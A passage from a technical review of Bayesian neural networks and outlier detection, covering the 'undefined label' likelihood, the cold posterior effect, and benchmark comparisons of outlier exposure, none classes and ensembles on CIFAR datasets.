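One radio labelled "undefined" removes as much disagreement between networks as one radio under the exposure loss, mostly by ruling out very confident networks. After a hundred radios, three times as much disagreement remains with the undefined label as with the exposure loss. About 28% of the posterior is then still on networks that give "cat" a probability below 40% or above 60%, compared with about 4% under the exposure loss. Disagreement would eventually disappear in both cases, so the flat likelihood only delays agreement on 50/50.

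### Conditioning on both datasets

The posterior combines a prior over weights with the labelled images and the outliers. Its logarithm is, up to a constant,

$$\log p(\theta) \;+\; S\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log\Big(1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x'_j)^S\Big)$$

The factor $S$ in front of the labelled images links this model to tempered posteriors. Each labelled image has one recorded label, but that label represents $S$ people who agreed, so the image's likelihood is the usual one raised to the power $S$.

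Sampling from this posterior requires no special method. Langevin dynamics, the Monte Carlo method that Aitchison used for image networks, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that raises the log posterior and adds random noise. Including outliers only adds a term to the gradient at each step.

In a real dataset, however, the images that people disagreed about are gone. Aitchison shows that each discarded image should then contribute the factor

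$$\int p(x)\Big(1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)^S\Big)\,dx$$

which is the average probability of disagreement over all the images that labellers might have seen. Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows the distribution $p(x)$. Tempered posteriors leave the factor out. Wang and Aitchison's outliers fill this gap by supplying particular images at which to evaluate the probability of disagreement.

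The proxy outliers are substitutes for the discarded images. Nobody showed the proxies to ten people, so the modeller assumes that ten people would have disagreed about their labels. This assumption is a firmer basis than a soft label, because one could check it by asking people.

Aitchison used a Gaussian process on data simulated from the curation model to test the effect of leaving out the undefined images. When inference included these images and used the correct likelihood, the ordinary posterior gave the best predictions. With the usual setup, which leaves them out and gives each remaining label the weight of one person, a sharpened posterior did better. The best power was close to $S$ but not equal to it.

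### How common are undefined labels?

The formulas so far also determine how often labels should be undefined, and this rate can conflict with the training set. Suppose a network gives the label "cat" a probability of 95% for a clear photograph of a cat. With ten labellers, 40% of such photographs should end up undefined under the model. But the share of outliers in the training set depends on how many outlier images somebody chose to download, not on how often labellers disagree.

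Wang and Aitchison therefore include a base-rate term, $c$, which the model learns along with the weights. Such a term can enter the formulas in more than one way. The usual correction for outcomes that a dataset contains at artificial rates is to multiply their odds by a constant. If an undefined image is $c$ times as likely to enter the training set as an image with an agreed label, the probabilities become

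$$P(y = k \mid x, \theta, c) = \frac{p_k^S}{A + c\,(1 - A)}, \qquad P(\text{undefined} \mid x, \theta, c) = \frac{c\,(1 - A)}{A + c\,(1 - A)}$$

where $A = \sum_k p_k^S$ is the probability that the labellers agree. Setting $c = 1$ gives the original formulas.

With $c = 0.01$, the network in the example gives the recorded label "cat" a probability of 99.3% instead of 60%. It no longer has to be almost certain about every cat to fit data in which few cat photographs are undefined.

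The base rate also changes the evidence from outliers. With $c = 0.01$, the probability of an undefined label is 0.84 for a 50/50 network and 0.26 for a 70/30 network, so one radio favours the first by a factor of 3.3 instead of 1.03. If outliers are rare in the training set, disagreement is likely only if the network is close to 50/50. With this correction, the nearly flat likelihood in the first table depends on a base rate near or above 1 as well as on the number of labellers.

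### The two-moons experiment

Wang and Aitchison illustrate the method with the two-moons dataset, whose two classes form interlocking crescents in the plane. They compare a Bayesian network trained on the labelled points alone with one that also conditions on outliers.

Without conditioning on outliers, the individual networks' predictions are uncertain mainly near the boundary between the crescents. Further away, each network's predictions can be confident, so high uncertainty has to come from disagreement between networks. Conditioning on outliers makes the individual networks' predictions uncertain where the outliers lie, which raises aleatoric uncertainty there.

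This is because the likelihood penalizes confidence at outliers. ReLU networks tend to become very confident far from the data, but a network that is 99.9% confident at an outlier gives the undefined label a hundredth of the probability that a 50/50 network does. Ten such outliers lower its posterior odds relative to the 50/50 network by a factor of about $10^{20}$. The sampled networks' logits therefore have to become similar again beyond the crescents while still separating the two classes.

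The experiment shows the mechanism clearly, but it is an easy test because the data are two-dimensional and a modest number of outliers can surround them. This is not possible for images, since no collection of photographs can surround a class.

### What becomes of the original difficulty

Outlier exposure was hard to state in Bayesian terms partly because its loss did not correspond to an observation. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the form of the outlier loss as a design choice that depends on the task and the detector. They suggest that when class sizes are unequal, the target for outliers could be the class frequencies instead of equal probabilities. In the curation model, the account of labelling determines the form of the outlier term, which favours equal probabilities whatever the class sizes.

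The modeller still has to choose $S$, and nobody knows its true value for most datasets. But unlike the weight $\lambda$ in the exposure loss, $S$ represents a real quantity, and it affects both the labelled images and the outliers. The modeller therefore cannot increase the influence of the outliers without also changing what the labels of ordinary photographs mean.

The model also leaves open whether epistemic uncertainty should rise on outliers. The undefined label is evidence that individual labellers are unsure, so it raises the aleatoric uncertainty of the networks that remain plausible. No term in the posterior rewards or penalises disagreement between networks. Epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement that remains after updating the prior on both datasets, and it can rise or fall.

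In the Beta(1, 1) example it fell from the start, because the prior was uniform over the networks' predictions for radios. It rises if we start instead from the earlier posterior, which has 99% of its weight on networks that give "cat" a probability of 0.99 and the other 1% spread evenly over all probabilities.

| Undefined radios observed | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
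| 0 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The first radio makes the confident networks less plausible without eliminating them, so the posterior is divided between two groups. After ten radios, the confident group has almost no weight. The remaining networks still differ somewhat, and epistemic uncertainty is about three times as high as at the start. This rise would be gone after a hundred radios. Nobody had to specify it in the prior or reward it in a loss.

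This fits Wang and Aitchison's view that the networks should all end up predicting that the radio's label is random. It fits the crayon cat less well, because the model treats any drawings of cats in the outlier set as images that people could not agree on, which is false. The harm is limited because a network can give a drawing a 70% probability of "cat" with only a small penalty, at least when $c$ is near 1.

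The undefined label also does less damage than the exposure loss where ordinary images and outliers overlap. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed what an ideal network learns from the exposure loss, and the same calculation works for the undefined label. Suppose a certain kind of clear cat picture is equally common in both sets. With $c = 1$, the ideal network matches the observed rates by setting $p_{\text{cat}}^{10}$ to about one half, which gives a single labeller a 93% chance of saying "cat", compared with 55% for the exposure loss with ten classes. But if all such pictures are in the outlier set, the ideal prediction is uniform under both methods.

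### Compared with a none class

Like a none class, an undefined label adds one outcome to the original $K$, but it has no network output or weights of its own. Its probability is a fixed function of the ordinary class probabilities, so a network can make disagreement between labellers probable only by spreading probability across the classes.

Zhang and LeCun (2015), in *Universum Prescription*, compared a none class that has its own weights, which they call a dustbin class, with a version that has none. In the second version, which they call a background class, the extra logit is a constant. With the constant set to zero, its probability is

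$$P(\text{background} \mid x, \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

They trained the networks on labelled images and on unlabelled images that they assumed belonged to none of the classes, then measured classification error on ordinary test images.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Uniform target | Dustbin class | Background class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
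| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 37.6% | 36.2% | 32.8% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet | 34.4% | 34.6% | 33.7% | 34.7% |

The dustbin class gave the lowest error on all three datasets. Zhang and LeCun believe that it adapts better to the unlabelled images because it has its own weights. This suggests that a none class without weights is less accurate, but the result does not carry over directly to undefined labels, because the probability of the background class depends on the size of the logits. Logits of 3 and 3 give it a probability of 2%, and logits of −3 and −3 give it 91%, although both networks predict 50/50. The probability of an undefined label is 99.8% for both.

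A model with a none class can also use any feature that marks the training outliers, such as a typical background or image style, even if that feature doesn't help tell cats from dogs. This helps if later outliers share the feature. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* describes its explicit outlier class as an upper bound "of sorts" on what is achievable when the outliers are known and labelled in advance, which it calls a demanding assumption. Adding an output for this class also disrupted the features of a network that had already learned the task, so training had to restart from ImageNet weights. Neither an undefined label nor the exposure loss requires a new output.

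Because the curation model has no separate output for outliers, it cannot distinguish them from ordinary images that are themselves ambiguous. In the earlier coin example, it predicts that labellers would disagree about both the common side of the coin and the poker chips, so, like outlier exposure, it cannot tell them apart. This is consistent within the model, which implies that a photograph of the common side would never have entered the dataset, but it does not help a user who needs to tell coins from chips.

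### Images that people agreed about

The same model can also make use of unlabelled images that did pass the selection. If we know that the labellers agreed but not on which class, the likelihood is

$$P(\text{agreed} \mid x, \theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)^S$$

This likelihood is the opposite of the one for an undefined label. It is highest when the network predicts some class with certainty, so an unlabelled photograph from a curated collection is evidence against networks that are uncertain about its class. Aitchison describes this as evidence that no class boundary passes through the region around the photograph.

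Ganev and Aitchison, in *Semi-supervised learning with a principled likelihood*, use it to explain semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. One common technique, entropy minimisation, rewards confident predictions on the unlabelled images. Jensen's inequality connects it to the likelihood of agreement:

$$\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \cdot p_k^{S-1} \;\ge\; (S-1)\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

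The right-hand side is $-(S-1)$ times the entropy of the prediction. Lowering the entropy therefore raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Pseudo-labelling treats the network's most probable class as the label. This corresponds to keeping only the largest term in the sum, which also gives a lower bound.

Ganev and Aitchison used this likelihood to build a Bayesian version of semi-supervised learning. With only 40 labelled images from CIFAR-10, it reached 92.2% accuracy, compared with 88.6% in the original paper on FixMatch, a leading semi-supervised method. This result supports using the likelihood of agreement to learn from unlabelled images. It only indirectly supports the undefined label, which applies the other half of the same formula to images that nobody was asked to label.

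## Does the labelling model describe how datasets are really made?

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet inspired the curation model, in which an image is kept only if all its labellers choose the same class, but neither dataset was made exactly this way.

Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes CIFAR-10 as a labelled subset of the 80 million tiny images collection. Aitchison reports that the labellers were students, paid by the hour rather than by the image, who were told that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly leaving one out. Krizhevsky then checked every label, but he already knew what each label was, so his approval was not an independent vote. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, add that the students had to reject images with several equally prominent objects. Noci, Roth and colleagues could not find out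 how many people labelled each image or whether all of them had to agree.

For ImageNet, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw candidate images with the definition of one class and judged whether each image contained an object of that class. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), several workers judged each image until a confidence score reached a threshold, which did not guarantee that they all agreed. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) showed ImageNet images to 40 new annotators. For some images, all 36 annotators whose answers were recorded accepted the class, and for others none did.

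In both cases people decided whether to accept an image, whereas the model has them choose between classes. Workers asked whether the radio image shows a cat would all say no and so reject it unanimously, but in the model they reject it when they disagree about its class.

### The puzzle behind the model

Aitchison built the model to explain the cold posterior effect, the name Wenzel and colleagues gave in 2020 to the finding that sharpened posteriors often predict better. Researchers usually state the amount of sharpening as a temperature $T$, with the posterior raised to the power $1/T$. The model raises the likelihood to the power $S$, which corresponds to a temperature of about $1/S$, or 0.1 for ten labellers. Sharpening a Gaussian prior as well only reduces its variance, so including the prior makes little difference.

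A sharpened likelihood is not a probability distribution over the classes, because its values don't sum to one. If a network gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5, raising both to the tenth power leaves a total of about 0.002. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) notes that Wenzel and colleagues considered giving the missing probability to an extra class that never appears in the data, but dismissed the idea as incoherent. The curation model explains this class as the undefined label, which never appears because somebody discarded its examples.

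### Galaxies, extra labels and wrong labels

Aitchison tested this explanation on Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy images, each classified by shape by about 50 volunteers. The images were selected for reasons such as brightness, not for agreement among people about them. Aitchison took 12,500 galaxies at random and another 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most, keeping the same balance of nine classes. Each set provided 2,500 training images and 10,000 test images.

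Lowering the temperature changed the test error and the test log-likelihood by a factor of about three on the curated set, but by only about 20% on the random set. This is good evidence that selection can strengthen the effect. It doesn't isolate the influence of the training labels, though, because the curated test galaxies were easier too.

The next test used CIFAR-10H, which provides about 50 new human labels for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Almost half of the images had unanimous labels, and more than three quarters had at most two dissenting labels. Aitchison trained on these images and tested on the usual 50,000 training images. Sharpening helped a great deal when training used one label per image, but far less when it used all 50, as the theory predicts.

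However, 50 labels also make the likelihood about 50 times stronger, which is almost the same as sharpening it. Aitchison accepts this but argues that Bayesian inference should use all the labels. Noci and colleagues repeated the experiment with one label per image, smoothed slightly towards uniform and given 50 times the usual weight. The effect disappeared again, even without the extra human labels. With human labels, ten per image were enough to remove the effect, and it appeared only with five or fewer. The strength of the likelihood therefore matters, but we cannot infer from the best temperature how many people labelled an image.

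Aitchison also replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with wrong ones. As the share of wrong labels grew, sharpening stopped helping and then became harmful. The theory predicts this, because random errors remove the reliability that selection creates. But any theory in which the usual model assumes noisier labels than CIFAR-10 has would predict the same result. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) gives this more general interpretation.

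### Curation, augmentation and the prior

Noci and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes. They first used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which are both curated, without data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly cropped, flipped or otherwise altered copies of each image. The ordinary posterior then performed close to the best on both datasets. If curation alone were enough to produce a strong effect, it should have appeared here.

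They could still produce the effect by artificial curation. They trained a network on part of SVHN and used its predicted probabilities to draw labels from $S$ simulated people, keeping only the images on which all $S$ agreed. Sharpening helped when they selected the test images this way too, but not when they selected only the training images. Aitchison had similarly found in simulated data that the best temperature stayed near 1 if the test set included the images that people disagreed about.

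Selection makes the labels of the remaining test images unusually predictable. Suppose each of three people has a 90% chance of labelling an image "cat" and a 10% chance of labelling it "dog", and the image is kept only if all three agree. Then 99.9% of the kept images have the label "cat". Extra confidence helps on these images but not on unselected ones. So even where curation causes the effect, a sharper posterior may be better only for a curated test set.

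Noci and colleagues then trained on random subsets of SVHN. A random subset's labels are as clean as the full dataset's, so the curation theory predicts the same best temperature at every size. Instead, the effect grew stronger as the subset shrank from 32,768 images to 4,096. Because the prior has more influence when there are fewer data, they concluded that the prior was partly responsible. The same experiment on CIFAR-10 produced almost no effect, which limits how far this conclusion generalizes. They found that artificial curation, augmentation and the prior could each produce the effect, and they doubted that any single cause explains it in practice.

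### How much does curation explain?

Kapoor and colleagues attribute most of the effect to augmentation. If training draws one of $K$ altered copies of an image at each step, the resulting posterior gives each copy a weight of $1/K$:

$$p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{K} p\big(y_i \mid t_j(x_i), \theta\big)^{1/K}$$

Here $t_j(x_i)$ is the $j$-th copy of image $x_i$. With four copies whose predictions are unrelated, the original image counts as only a quarter of an observation. A temperature of 1/4 would undo this. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the best temperature (by test log-likelihood) was 1 with simple flips, between 0.01 and 0.1 with random crops, and 0.0001 or lower with a very varied set of alterations. The labels were the same throughout, so curation cannot explain these differences.

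Nabarro, Fortuin, Aitchison and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, had defended the curation theory against this kind of evidence. They built augmentation into the model by averaging a network's predictions over the altered copies, which gives a valid likelihood. The effect remained in most versions. They argue that augmentation improves predictions, so a model that includes it is closer to the truth. On this view, the effect is absent without augmentation because the model is wrong, and curation or the prior remains the likely cause. Kapoor and colleagues call this interpretation "highly questionable", because a valid likelihood can still describe the data badly, and the need to sharpen the posterior would itself be a sign of a poor model.

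They also obtained good results at a temperature of 1 by using a prior that favours confident predictions on the training images. In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) found that the calculation behind those results had also changed the likelihood. Marek and colleagues' corrected prior nearly matched a cold posterior without changing the likelihood. Good predictions from a sharpened likelihood are therefore weak evidence that there were several labellers, since a different prior can produce them too.

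More recent work has found causes that don't involve labellers. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports the effect in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression with a common variational approximation that treats the weights as independent. It shows that the effect can arise there even when the prior and likelihood are correct and there is no augmentation.

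For example, suppose a model has two weights, each with a prior variance of 1, and all the data lie along the diagonal, where the two inputs are equal. Suppose also that the exact posterior variance is 0.010 along the diagonal and 1 at right angles to it. The approximation gives 0.020 in both directions. A temperature of about 0.5 would correct the variance along the diagonal, but correcting it at right angles would take a temperature of 50. Consistent with this, Odgers and colleagues find that cold posteriors help on inputs like the training data and warm ones help on outliers. A temperature chosen for accuracy on ordinary inputs could therefore make outlier detection worse.

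*The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) analyses how sharpening the likelihood changes another failure of approximation. In very wide linear networks, the best variational approximation can return to the prior regardless of the data.

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) concluded that nobody had fully explained the effect. Later results have added to the list of causes but have not narrowed it to one. Curation probably contributes, because it makes labels cleaner than they would be under the usual model. The evidence does not support the more specific claim that the best temperature reflects the number of labellers.

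### When agreement and correctness come apart

Besides needing clean labels, the outlier likelihood treats disagreement between labellers as the sign that an image has no correct class. But labellers can disagree about an image that has a correct class, and they can agree on a label for an image that has none.

People may agree on a wrong class. If each labeller has a 95% chance of calling a wolf a dog, ten labellers will all choose "dog" more often than not. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) shows an ImageNet image of a camel spider labelled "tick". Mechanical Turk workers could choose "tick", "scorpion", both or neither, and still got it wrong. People may also disagree about an image that has a correct class. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that annotators often accept several ImageNet labels for an image that they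 think shows only one object.

This objection applies to the likelihood itself. A network that predicted labellers perfectly would predict that they agree on the wolf, so it would not flag the wolf as an outlier. Adding wolves to the outlier set might improve detection, but the added data would record disagreements that probably would not happen. The labelling model fits the radio better, provided that people really do guess at random. If most of them picked the first option on the list instead, they would agree about radios too.

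### Labellers who influence each other

Wang and Aitchison assume that all labellers have the same probability $p_k$ of choosing class $k$ and answer independently. Differences between people are not a problem if a new random group labels each image, because $p_k$ is then the share of the population that would choose class $k$. Influences shared by a whole group are more of a problem.

Suppose ambiguous instructions lead ten labellers to favour the same label, which is equally likely to be "cat" or "dog", and each chooses it with a probability of 90%. Each labeller's overall chance of choosing either label is 50%, so the formula gives a 99.8% chance that they disagree. The true chance is 65%, about what the formula gives for two or three independent people. A smaller $S$ would correct part of the error. Disagreement still becomes more likely as people become less sure, as the formula predicts.

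### Images that nobody rejected

The images that CIFAR-10's labellers rejected are not available, and the creators of the larger tiny-images collection have withdrawn it. The UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page links the withdrawal to sensitive content. Wang and Aitchison instead used unlabelled ImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR's image size.

This substitute contains many pictures of dogs, cats, ships and trucks, which are CIFAR-10 classes. Labellers would agree on most of these pictures, but the model counts every one as a disagreement. If one in ten clear dog pictures came from the outlier set, the ideal network (with no base-rate correction) would give a single labeller a 99% chance of saying "dog", because $0.99^{10}$ is about 0.9. The harm is small at that rate but grows with the overlap.

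ImageNet also lacks many of the images the students would have rejected. Its workers selected images that contained a recognisable object, so blurred pets and unidentifiable pictures should be rare. It therefore represents images outside CIFAR's classes much better than ambiguous images of those classes.

Both problems concern the choice of data and do not invalidate the likelihood. One could remove the overlapping classes, or show the proxy images to people and record their answers.

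### Ten labellers and a fitted base rate

Wang and Aitchison set $S = 10$, following Aitchison's guess that the effective number for CIFAR-10 might be even larger than ten. Aitchison based that guess on the high agreement in CIFAR-10H, but those images had already passed selection. Aitchison acknowledges that $S$ cannot be estimated without knowing the distribution of images before selection. TensorFlow distributes a version of CIFAR-10 with several new human labels for each training image, but these labels also cover only images that passed selection.

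In the paper's notation, the base rate $c$ is the logarithm of the multiplier used earlier, so zero means no correction. It adjusts for how many outliers the experimenter put in the training set, so its fitted value does not estimate how often labellers disagree.

Wang and Aitchison's objective also keeps a weight $\lambda$ on the outliers. It averages over photographs and outliers separately, as the exposure objective does, so with their choice of $\lambda = 1$ the outliers would count as 50,000 observations for CIFAR-10, however many there were. They expect $c$ to correct for any mismatch between the two kinds of image, but it can correct the proportions, not the amount of evidence that the outliers provide.

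These are weaknesses in how the formula is applied. The formula is valid for any number $S$ of independent labellers, and one could choose $S$ by asking that many people to label the data.

### Two claims that can fail separately

Even if augmentation caused the whole cold posterior effect, if ten people had to call a radio a cat or a dog and chose independently, the probability that they disagree would still be one minus the probability that they all give the same answer. The case for an undefined label depends only on this probability, so it doesn't require a correct explanation of cold posteriors.

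The model would have to treat ordinary photographs differently, however, because there would be less reason to raise their likelihood to the tenth power. Bayes' rule allows a different number of labellers for each image, so a model could give each ordinary photograph one label and each outlier ten. But then the two kinds of data would no longer share the same $S$. Unless somebody asked ten people about each outlier, the modeller would again be free to choose how much the outliers count.

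Likewise, even if curation fully explained cold posteriors, the outlier likelihood would still be untested. Every image in CIFAR-10H belongs to one of the ten classes, so the labels people gave don't show how they would label a radio, which belongs to none of them.

Wang and Aitchison's image experiments partly separate the two claims. They raised the likelihood to the tenth power in both their model and the ordinary Bayesian network, which was trained without outliers, so a sharper likelihood alone cannot explain any advantage their model has over the ordinary network.

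## How well do Bayesian networks trained on outliers detect new ones?

Wang and Aitchison (2021) found that a Bayesian network trained with undefined labels detected every kind of test outlier better than an ordinary network trained with outlier exposure. Kristiadi and colleagues (2022) tested other likelihoods and more kinds of Bayesian network, with less consistent results. They found that training on outliers helped a great deal, but making the network Bayesian often added little.

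### Undefined labels on photographs

Wang and Aitchison trained every network on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, using the same 40-layer image architecture, WideResNet-40-2. They compared a Bayesian network trained without outliers, an ordinary network trained with the 2018 outlier exposure loss, and a Bayesian network trained with their own likelihood. The training outliers were downsized ImageNet photographs.

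They approximated the posterior with a cyclical sampler, which takes large steps to reach a new region of weights and then smaller ones to explore it. They ran four cycles of 50 epochs and saved three networks at the end of each cycle, so each Bayesian prediction averages twelve networks. They used total uncertainty as the score for every method. The table gives AUROCs averaged over six training runs. The synthetic images are two kinds of random noise and a set of computer-generated blobs.

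| Training set | Test outliers | Bayesian, no outliers | Outlier exposure | Bayesian, undefined labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic images | 0.916 | 0.938 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.904 | 0.933 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-100 | Synthetic images | 0.892 | 0.878 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 0.760 | 0.752 | 0.851 |
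| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.810 | 0.779 | 0.897 |

On textures and house numbers, the new method's lead over each alternative was more than three times the lead's standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Detection was still poor on CIFAR-100. To catch 95% of the textures, the new method would have to flag 58% of the ordinary images (its FPR95, with outliers as the positive class).

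The two Bayesian networks differ mainly in whether they trained on outliers, so their results are good evidence that this training helps. The comparison with plain outlier exposure is harder to interpret because it changes both the loss on outliers and the number of networks, from one to twelve. Wang and Aitchison did not train a single network with undefined labels or a Bayesian network with any other outlier likelihood, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the likelihood and how much from averaging the networks. Averaging can improve detection by itself. In Kristiadi and colleagues' experiments, which used no outliers in training, a single ordinary CIFAR-10 network missed 52% of outliers and an ensemble of five missed 32%. We also can't tell whether epistemic uncertainty rose on outliers, because the score combines it with aleatoric uncertainty.

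The baselines may also have been weak. Kristiadi and colleagues tested the same pair, CIFAR-10 against house numbers, and also used shrunken ImageNet images as training outliers. Their ordinary network reached an AUROC of 0.956 without outliers and 0.982 with outlier exposure. Both exceed the 0.933 that Wang and Aitchison report for outlier exposure, and 0.982 is slightly higher than the result of Wang and Aitchison's own method. The architectures and training schedules differed, so this comparison doesn't rank the methods, but it makes the size of that method's lead less convincing.

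### Four other likelihoods

Kristiadi and colleagues tested the none class, soft labels, mixed labels and the exposure loss as a likelihood, each with both a Laplace approximation over all layers and a variational approximation over the last layer only. They chose these crude approximations to find out whether training on outliers could make even simple Bayesian networks competitive.

Kristiadi and colleagues' FPR95 values are not comparable with those of Wang and Aitchison, who count outliers as positives. Kristiadi and colleagues don't specify the positive class, but it is almost certainly ordinary images, which would make FPR95 the share of outliers that the detector accepts as ordinary. For one outlier set, photographs of classrooms, the values for single networks differ by multiples of a third of a percentage point, which fits a count over 300 outliers but not over the thousands of ordinary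 test images.

The table shows FPR95 in percent, averaged over six kinds of outlier.

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 17.7 | 69.4 | 22.4 | 52.4 | 81.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 10.6 | 61.4 | 10.1 | 32.3 | 73.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 5.4 | 16.2 | 2.1 | 22.8 | 54.0 |
| Laplace, no outliers | 19.4 | 68.7 | 17.1 | 53.6 | 81.3 |
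| Laplace, none class | 6.6 | 8.3 | 1.5 | 20.1 | 47.4 |
| Laplace, soft labels | 2.2 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 38.5 | 60.9 |
| Laplace, mixed labels | 5.5 | 14.3 | 1.1 | 21.8 | 52.5 |
| Laplace, exposure likelihood | 5.4 | 17.0 | 1.1 | 23.3 | 53.9 |
| Variational, no outliers | 25.7 | 63.3 | 22.0 | 36.5 | 77.6 |
| Variational, none class | 7.5 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 28.0 | 49.9 |

Training on outliers improved the Laplace approximation's outlier detection on all five datasets, whichever likelihood it used. The none class worked best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while soft labels worked best on the easier datasets and worst on the harder ones. Nearly half of the none class's average gain on CIFAR-10 came from one outlier set, uniform random noise, where FPR95 fell from 93% to zero.

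These results support Kristiadi and colleagues' hypothesis that Bayesian networks had lagged behind because they had not trained on outliers. They are much weaker evidence that Bayesian networks do better than non-Bayesian ones when both train on outliers. The two most closely matched methods, plain outlier exposure and the Laplace approximation with the exposure likelihood, apply almost the same loss to outliers, and their FPR95 values are within about a point of each other on every dataset. With the variational approximation, all four likelihoods did worse than plain outlier exposure on CIFAR-10.

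The none class did better than plain outlier exposure by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.6 on CIFAR-100. We can't credit this gain to the Laplace approximation, because there was no ordinary network with a none class for comparison. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' ordinary networks, a none class did slightly worse than outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on CIFAR-100, so some of the CIFAR-100 gain may come from the extra class.

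Differences of a few points may also be due to chance variation between training runs. Kristiadi and colleagues averaged five rounds of prediction but appear to have trained each network only once, since the results for their ordinary networks don't vary. In Wang and Aitchison's six runs of outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, the FPR95 for house numbers had a standard error of 2.5 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 6 points between runs.

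### Better samplers and ensembles

A Laplace approximation covers only the weights near those of one trained network, so results from it may understate what Bayesian inference can add. Kristiadi and colleagues also added a none class to a variational network with Bayesian weights in every layer, to a cyclical sampler of the kind Wang and Aitchison used, and to an ensemble of five networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95, without and with outliers | CIFAR-100 FPR95, without and with outliers | CIFAR-100 accuracy, without and with outliers |
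| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variational, all layers | 65.0 / 40.9 | 85.4 / 56.2 | 70.4% / 67.1% |
| Cyclical sampler | 60.3 / 25.0 | 81.0 / 43.0 | 74.0% / 71.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 32.3 / 17.0 | 73.3 / 44.4 | 80.0% / 79.0% |

With a none class, the cyclical sampler was slightly worse than plain outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 (25.0 against 22.8) but 11 points better on CIFAR-100. The ensemble did better than plain exposure on both. The paper's best results came from the ensemble on CIFAR-10 and the sampler on CIFAR-100, which suggests that averaging over quite different networks still helps after training on outliers. It also takes more compute, since the ensemble requires five full training runs. Accuracy fell in all three cases, by 0.8 to 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1 to 3.3 points on CIFAR-100.

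Shen and colleagues also found mixed results in 2023, using noisy copies of the training images as outliers. A variational network with exposure training detected house numbers better than plain exposure did when both were trained on MNIST (AUROC 0.995 against 0.975), but it was worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images when both were trained on house numbers (0.937 against 0.949).

Their own method tries to increase disagreement between sampled networks on outliers. It attaches small Bayesian modules to an ordinary network and trains only those modules on outliers, which protects accuracy. Training pushes the modules away from the posterior they would have if every outlier had a uniform label. This favours weights with a large variance and sampled networks that are each confident about outliers, whereas the exposure loss penalises that confidence.

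The AUROC for detecting house numbers after training on MNIST was 0.976 without outliers and 0.994 with this objective. When Shen and colleagues reversed the objective, pulling the modules towards the uniform-label posterior, the AUROC was 0.989. The two objectives should have opposite effects on disagreement, but their AUROCs differed by only about as much as those of repeated runs. On this easy pair of datasets, using outliers at all mattered more than whether training encouraged the networks to agree or disagree about them.

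### Outliers that resemble ordinary images

Using ImageNet or other web photographs as training outliers consistently does little to help a network trained on CIFAR-10 detect images from CIFAR-100, or the reverse. The averages obscure this failure. The two datasets contain similar small photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects, but have no classes in common. The table gives the percentage of outliers accepted.

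| Method | CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 outliers | CIFAR-100 network, CIFAR-10 outliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network (Kristiadi and colleagues) | 61.2 | 79.8 |
| Outlier exposure | 57.8 | 81.9 |
| Laplace, without / with none class | 61.4 / 59.6 | 79.5 / 80.9 |
| Cyclical sampler, without / with none class | 63.4 / 63.1 | 82.1 / 84.2 |
| Deep ensemble, without / with none class | 52.5 / 51.7 | 76.4 / 78.5 |
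| Ordinary network (Bitterwolf and colleagues) | 60.4 | 80.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 54.1 | 84.6 |
| None class, highest ordinary class probability | 55.2 | 84.5 |

With CIFAR-100 as the training set, outlier exposure made detection slightly worse in every comparison. In Kristiadi and colleagues' experiments, only the ensemble clearly helped in both directions, and it was not trained on outliers. This fits the idea that disagreement is most useful for unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training classes, although the ensemble was also the most accurate classifier. Wang and Aitchison did not test such outliers, and their three sets of synthetic images are relatively easy to detect.

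### Calibration

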